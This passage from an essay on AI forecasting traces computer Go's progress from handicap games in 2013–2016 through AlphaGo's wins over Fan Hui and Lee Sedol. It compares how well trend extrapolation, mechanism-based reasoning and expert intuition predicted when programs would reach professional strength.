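If Takemiya was a stone weaker than the best player in the world, every date moves back by six months to just over a year. According to Miles Brundage's *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, Hiroshi Yamashita had already published a similar extrapolation in 2011, predicting superhuman Go in four years.

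Most players who discussed computer Go's progress online expected it to stay fast for a while. When Zen reached 6 dan on KGS, yoyoma's thread *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012) included a poll on how long a program would take to hold 7 dan. Of 27 voters, 22 expected it within two years. It took almost four, and nobody had chosen the three-to-five-year option.

They were less confident about the professional level. One participant could not see how Monte Carlo tree search would find a move by the former champion Sakata whose value appeared only after a 21-move sequence. In Althöfer's thread *Provocative Question*, a player guessed that programs were at least five years from the top.

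*Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) argued that the existing version of Zen might become world champion with a few orders of magnitude more computing power. The gap between 5½ dan and a professional 9 dan is about 890 Elo points under the revised European formula. At 100 points per doubling, closing it takes nine doublings, or about 500 times the computing power. If speeds doubled every 18 to 24 months, that would take 13 to 18 years, until 2025 at the earliest. This forecast gives a much later date than the extrapolations because it assumes that programs improve only through faster computers.

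### Handicaps of three and four stones, 2013 to 2016

The fair handicap then stopped falling. These are the full-board games that professionals played against programs at three or four stones, from the list on computer-go.info:

| Date | Professional | Program | Handicap | Program's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | Yoshio Ishida, 9 dan | Crazy Stone and Zen | 4 | 1 of 2 |
| July 2013 | Ping-Chiang Chou, 5 dan | one of four programs | 4 | 0 of 1 |
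| March 2014 | Norimoto Yoda, 9 dan | Crazy Stone and Zen | 4 | 1 of 2 |
| March 2015 | Chikun Cho, 9 dan | DolBaram | 4 | 1 of 1 |
| March 2015 | Chikun Cho, 9 dan | Crazy Stone | 3 | 0 of 1 |
| 2015 | Miori Shimosaka, 2 dan | Zen | 3 | 0 of 1 |
| 2015 | Ping-Chiang Chou, 6 dan | Zen | 4 | 0 of 2 |
| 2015 | three professionals | Zen | 4 | 1 of 3 |
| November 2015 | Lian Xiao, 7 dan | DolBaram | 4 | 0 of 1 |
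| February 2016 | Atsushi Ida, 8 dan | Zen | 4 | 1 of 1 |
| March 2016 | Koichi Kobayashi, 9 dan | Zen and DarkForest | 3 | 1 of 2 |

Programs won five of 13 games at four stones, whereas Zen alone had won five of six in 2012. This probably doesn't mean that programs had become weaker, since the opponents differed and the samples are small. But if they had improved by one stone a year from 2012, they would have needed a handicap of only about half a stone by March 2015. Lian Xiao gave DolBaram four stones that November and won, then gave it five and won again.

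The table omits a three-stone win in June 2013 because the sources disagree about Zen's opponent. The British Go Association calls him a top professional, while computer-go.info lists him as a 9 dan on Tygem, another Go server.

Long games against an amateur also showed no progress. Franz-Josef Dickhut, a German 6 dan, beat Crazy Stone 3–1 in 2014 and Zen 3–1 in 2015, both without handicaps. The programs' two wins in eight games suggest a level of about 4 dan, probably between 2½ and 5. Zen's operators had already claimed 4 dan for longer games in 2011.

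A forecaster who started again in November 2015, assuming a four-stone gap that closed by one stone a year, would have moved the date from 2015 to 2019. Recent progress justified an even later date. Between March 2012 and January 2016 the highest KGS rank rose by one, or 0.26 ranks a year, and at that rate the remaining 3½ ranks would have taken until 2029.

Experts were cautious too. Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, told *Wired* in 2014 that beating the best players might take another ten years. His forecast implies a gain of 0.35 ranks a year, close to the recent rate on KGS. The Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go* (2016) quotes the researcher Viktoriya Krakovna, who recalled that many experts had not expected a program to master Go within the next decade.

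Others expected computers to master Go sooner. In *Go-bot, go*, Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) suggested that randomised search might master the game. In early 2015 Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of poker, told Brundage that it would take five years at most. Members of the forum thread *Go and AI* discussed a claim, apparently made by DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, that it would happen by 2016. If Hassabis did make the claim, he had inside knowledge of DeepMind's work.

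New technical evidence also came from deep neural networks, which programmers began using in late 2014. These networks learn to recognise patterns from large numbers of examples. The Chessprogramming wiki mentions one that beat GNU Go in 86 per cent of games without any search. GNU Go was a weak opponent by then, but no earlier program had played so well by pattern recognition alone.

### AlphaGo's two matches

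AlphaGo combined Monte Carlo tree search with two kinds of neural network. A policy network proposed moves. It had trained on 30 million moves by human experts until it could predict their choices 57 per cent of the time. A value network, which was a learned evaluation function, estimated who would win from a given position. AlphaGo also improved by playing against itself.

From 5 to 9 October 2015, AlphaGo played Fan Hui, a professional 2 dan and the European champion, and won all five formal games without a handicap. According to Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, no program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap before. Fan Hui won two of five informal games played with faster time limits.

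AlphaGo used 1,202 processors in that match. Wedd also lists 176 graphics chips on his graph page, but gives 48 in his list of matches. The lower number may be a mix-up with AlphaGo's single-machine version, which had 48 ordinary processors.

DeepMind announced the result on 27 January 2016. The next day Zen reached 7 dan on KGS, the rank that voters had expected by early 2014. Zen ran on a single server with 20 or 24 cores, depending on the source.

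In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul. Each player had two hours per game plus extra time. The match list does not include the hardware used for these games. The largest version in DeepMind's earlier tests used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips.

### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

Just before the Seoul match, Brundage wrote that he thought people were overstating AlphaGo's jump in strength. He had found no earlier program that used more than about 36 processors. With 48 processors and one graphics chip, AlphaGo would have been only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. More hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000. Going from one graphics chip to 280 is 8.1 doublings, so AlphaGo gained about 100 points per doubling, similar to the gain measured in tests of MoGo.

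AlphaGo also had a large collection of human games to learn from and a team of 15 to 20 people, while Go programs were usually written by one or two. Brundage argued that a forecaster should expect more progress when someone suddenly spends that much more on a problem. He also noted that other programs had started improving before DeepMind's announcement. Facebook's DarkForest had gained two or three ranks in a few months and reached a solid 5 dan. He accepted that AlphaGo might be a few years ahead of the reported trend, but thought it unclear whether it was ahead of a trend adjusted for money and computing power.

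Many others saw AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui as a break from the trend. Jon Diamond, president of the British Go Association, called it a "large, sudden jump in strength". Jonathan Schaeffer, quoted in Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*, called it "a huge leap forward". The figures that yoyoma collected support this view. AlphaGo won 494 of 495 even games against other programs, and when it gave them a four-stone handicap, it still beat Crazy Stone 77 per cent of the time and Zen 86 per cent.

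Hardware probably cannot account for a lead that large. AlphaGo had 50 to 60 times as many processors as Zen used in early 2016, or nearly six doublings. At 100 points each, those doublings would account for less than 600 of the 890 points between 5½ dan and a professional 9 dan, and processors spread over many machines add less than that. Graphics chips would add to the total, but the older programs could not use them. Brundage himself reports that AlphaGo without tree search outplayed existing programs that used it.

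Games played by other programs help to separate the effect of AlphaGo's method from that of its computing cluster. Chikun Cho gave Crazy Stone three stones in March 2015 and won. Late in 2016 he played Zen on even terms and won only 2–1. By then Zen used neural networks and ran on one server with 44 cores and four graphics chips. In 2017 it won one of three even games against leading players from China, Korea and Japan. A program on a single server had therefore reached roughly professional level about a year after AlphaGo. DeepMind's extra hardware probably brought the result forward by about a year, and the new method accounted for most of the remaining advance.

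AlphaGo arrived about a decade earlier than the slow progress of 2012 to 2015 implied, so it was a break from that trend. But it arrived almost exactly when a program of its strength would be expected from a gain of one stone a year after Takemiya's game.

The histories of computer Go and computer chess have more in common than Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* suggested when it called AlphaGo's rise "quite distinct from the trajectory of machines playing chess". Like AlphaGo, Deep Blue was a special project far ahead of the programs people could buy. The lead lasted longer in chess, where nine years passed before a program on an ordinary PC overtook the highest human rating.

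### Slope, mechanism and expert feeling

Each forecast implies a rate of progress, which makes forecasts from different years easier to compare. The table shows how many ranks programs still had to gain to reach 9 dan, and compares the implied rate with the actual rate from the date of the forecast to March 2016. The figures are based on assumed program levels of about 5 kyu in 2007 and 4 dan in 2011, and on treating Levy's forecast as if he had made it in 1997.

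| Forecast | Ranks needed | Ranks a year implied | Ranks a year that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hut, 1997: a hundred years | 18 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Levy: about 2035 | 18 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Foresight Exchange, 1997: 60 per cent by 2020 | 18 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Hsu, 2007: within ten years | 13 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Yamashita, 2011: four years | 5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Coulom, 2014: ten years | 3½ | 0.35 | 1.8 |
| Bowling, 2015: five years at most | 3½ | at least 0.7 | about 3 |

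The most accurate dates came from extending long-term trends. A trend over twenty years of Go includes the arrival of new methods, while the four years before AlphaGo's announcement showed almost none of the effect of those methods. Yamashita's date was only one year off, but this was partly luck, because he had not foreseen a slowdown. Chess programs improved more steadily, but forecasts from their trends were not much more precise. The top rating on the SSDF list rose by 62 points a year in the late 1980s, and at that rate it would have passed Kasparov's best rating in 2002, four years too early. The slower rate of the early 1990s would have given a date about five years too late.

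Forecasts based on how a program worked did well over short periods, when the forecaster knew the method. Brundage extrapolated AlphaGo's gains from extra computing to five minutes a move, estimated a rating near Lee's 3,500, and gave it a very good chance of beating him in Seoul. Over longer periods, people tended to assume the method would stay the same. Levy was right that programmers could not extract knowledge from experts, but programs eventually learned it from records of their games. Hsu was right that computers would master Go with much more computing power, though he chose the wrong search method.

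Expert intuition had the worst record. Hut's forecast was about eighty years too late, and Coulom's was about eight years too late. But Bowling was also an expert giving a quick answer, and he was right. Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of expert opinion on Go, and the best-known guesses may be the least accurate. Coulom's forecast may have been the most reasonable one possible based on the games of the two years before it.
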